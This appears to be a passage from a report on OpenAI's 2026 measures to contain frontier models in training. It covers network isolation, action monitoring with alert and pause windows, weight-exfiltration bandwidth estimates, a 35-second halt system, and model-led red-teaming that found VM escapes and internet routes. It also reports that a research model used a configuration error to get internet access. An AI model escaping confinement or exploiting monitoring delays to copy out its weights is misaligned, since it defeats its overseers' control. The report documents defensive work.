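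OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the first changes. OpenAI separated its riskier workloads from the internet so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed some shared services and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that staff and programs hold all the time.

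The company monitors its models' actions for data theft and unauthorized access, among other things. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the work. If both steps took the full time, a model sending out weights at 100 megabits per second would have sent 45 gigabytes by the pause, or 450 gigabytes at 1 gigabit per second. Monitoring on this scale uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

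By October, OpenAI had moved training offline. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models in training now use a stored version of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, says the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. Its findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

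The barriers had already failed once in ordinary use. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after monitors detected that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how these measures now work together. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models continually test the barriers. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the most capable research models' output also stops if that system becomes unavailable. OpenAI did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

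Copying weights takes far longer than 35 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, about 4.4 gigabytes could leave in that time, less than half a percent of a terabyte. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system gives the order, so how long it takes to notice the problem still matters more.

OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain its models, but weights are also much harder to steal from a training cluster with no route to the internet. This protection covers only part of a model's life, because once the model passes its safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems, and later its inference servers have to answer customers. Those servers hold the same weights and can't be cut off from the internet, so they still need the egress limit.

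OpenAI has said less about the stored files themselves. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company's framework calls for encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and running models in environments with restricted egress. These controls are close to those on the example bucket, but Blockport mentions no rule about which networks may read the files.
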